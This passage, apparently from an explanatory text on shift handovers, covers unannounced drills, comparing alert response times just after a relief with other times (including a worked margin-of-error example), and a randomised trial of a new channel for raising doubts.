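The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real reliefs. Sixty drills at 4 pm on weekdays with the best team on duty are very weak evidence of how a relief will go at midnight on a Sunday. Pryce should pick the times at random and not announce them. Even then, a company will change the procedure or the software long before it can run 3,000 drills. For the rarest and worst failures, it has to rely on safeguards that don't depend on the handover, such as a database that blocks all deletions.

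### Comparing delays near and far from relief

A team can use its logs from ordinary work to check whether people respond more slowly just after taking over. For each alert, software can measure the time until a person starts dealing with it. The team then compares response times for alerts in the first half-hour after a relief with those for alerts at least two hours from any relief. Comparing only the number of problems in each period wouldn't be enough, because the periods differ in length and in how much the agents are doing.

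Delays are often uneven, and one alert that waits three hours can distort an average. It is easier to compare the share that someone answers within five minutes. Suppose people answer 28 of 40 alerts in time just after a relief, and 36 of 40 at other times. The shares are 70% and 90%, a difference of 20 percentage points. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/40 + 0.9 × 0.1/40) ≈ 0.17

The true difference is therefore likely to be between 3 and 37 points. Relief probably slows this team down, but the team can't yet tell whether the effect is trivial or serious. Four times as many alerts in each group would halve the margin of error. At 30 alerts per eight-hour shift, about six a day fall in the half-hours after relief, so the team could collect 40 in a week and 160 in a month.

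The team should make the comparison separately for each shift. Otherwise, if most of the alerts near a relief come around midnight, it may mistake sleepiness for a bad handover. The team should also plant some problems at known times, because a problem that nobody notices has no recorded delay and would be missing from the figures.

Once the company has these measures, it can test a change to the handover more rigorously than the nine hospitals could. If Pryce wants to know whether a separate line for doubts helps, she could choose 20 of the 40 agents at random, use the new line only for them, and plant the same number of doubts in each half. The same people would hand over both halves at the same hour, so a new monitor or a quiet week would affect both equally. Reviewers might start writing better notes for the other 20 agents too, which would make the new line look less useful than it is.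 If that seemed likely, she could toss a coin each Monday to decide whether everyone uses the new line that week, though an answer would then take months.
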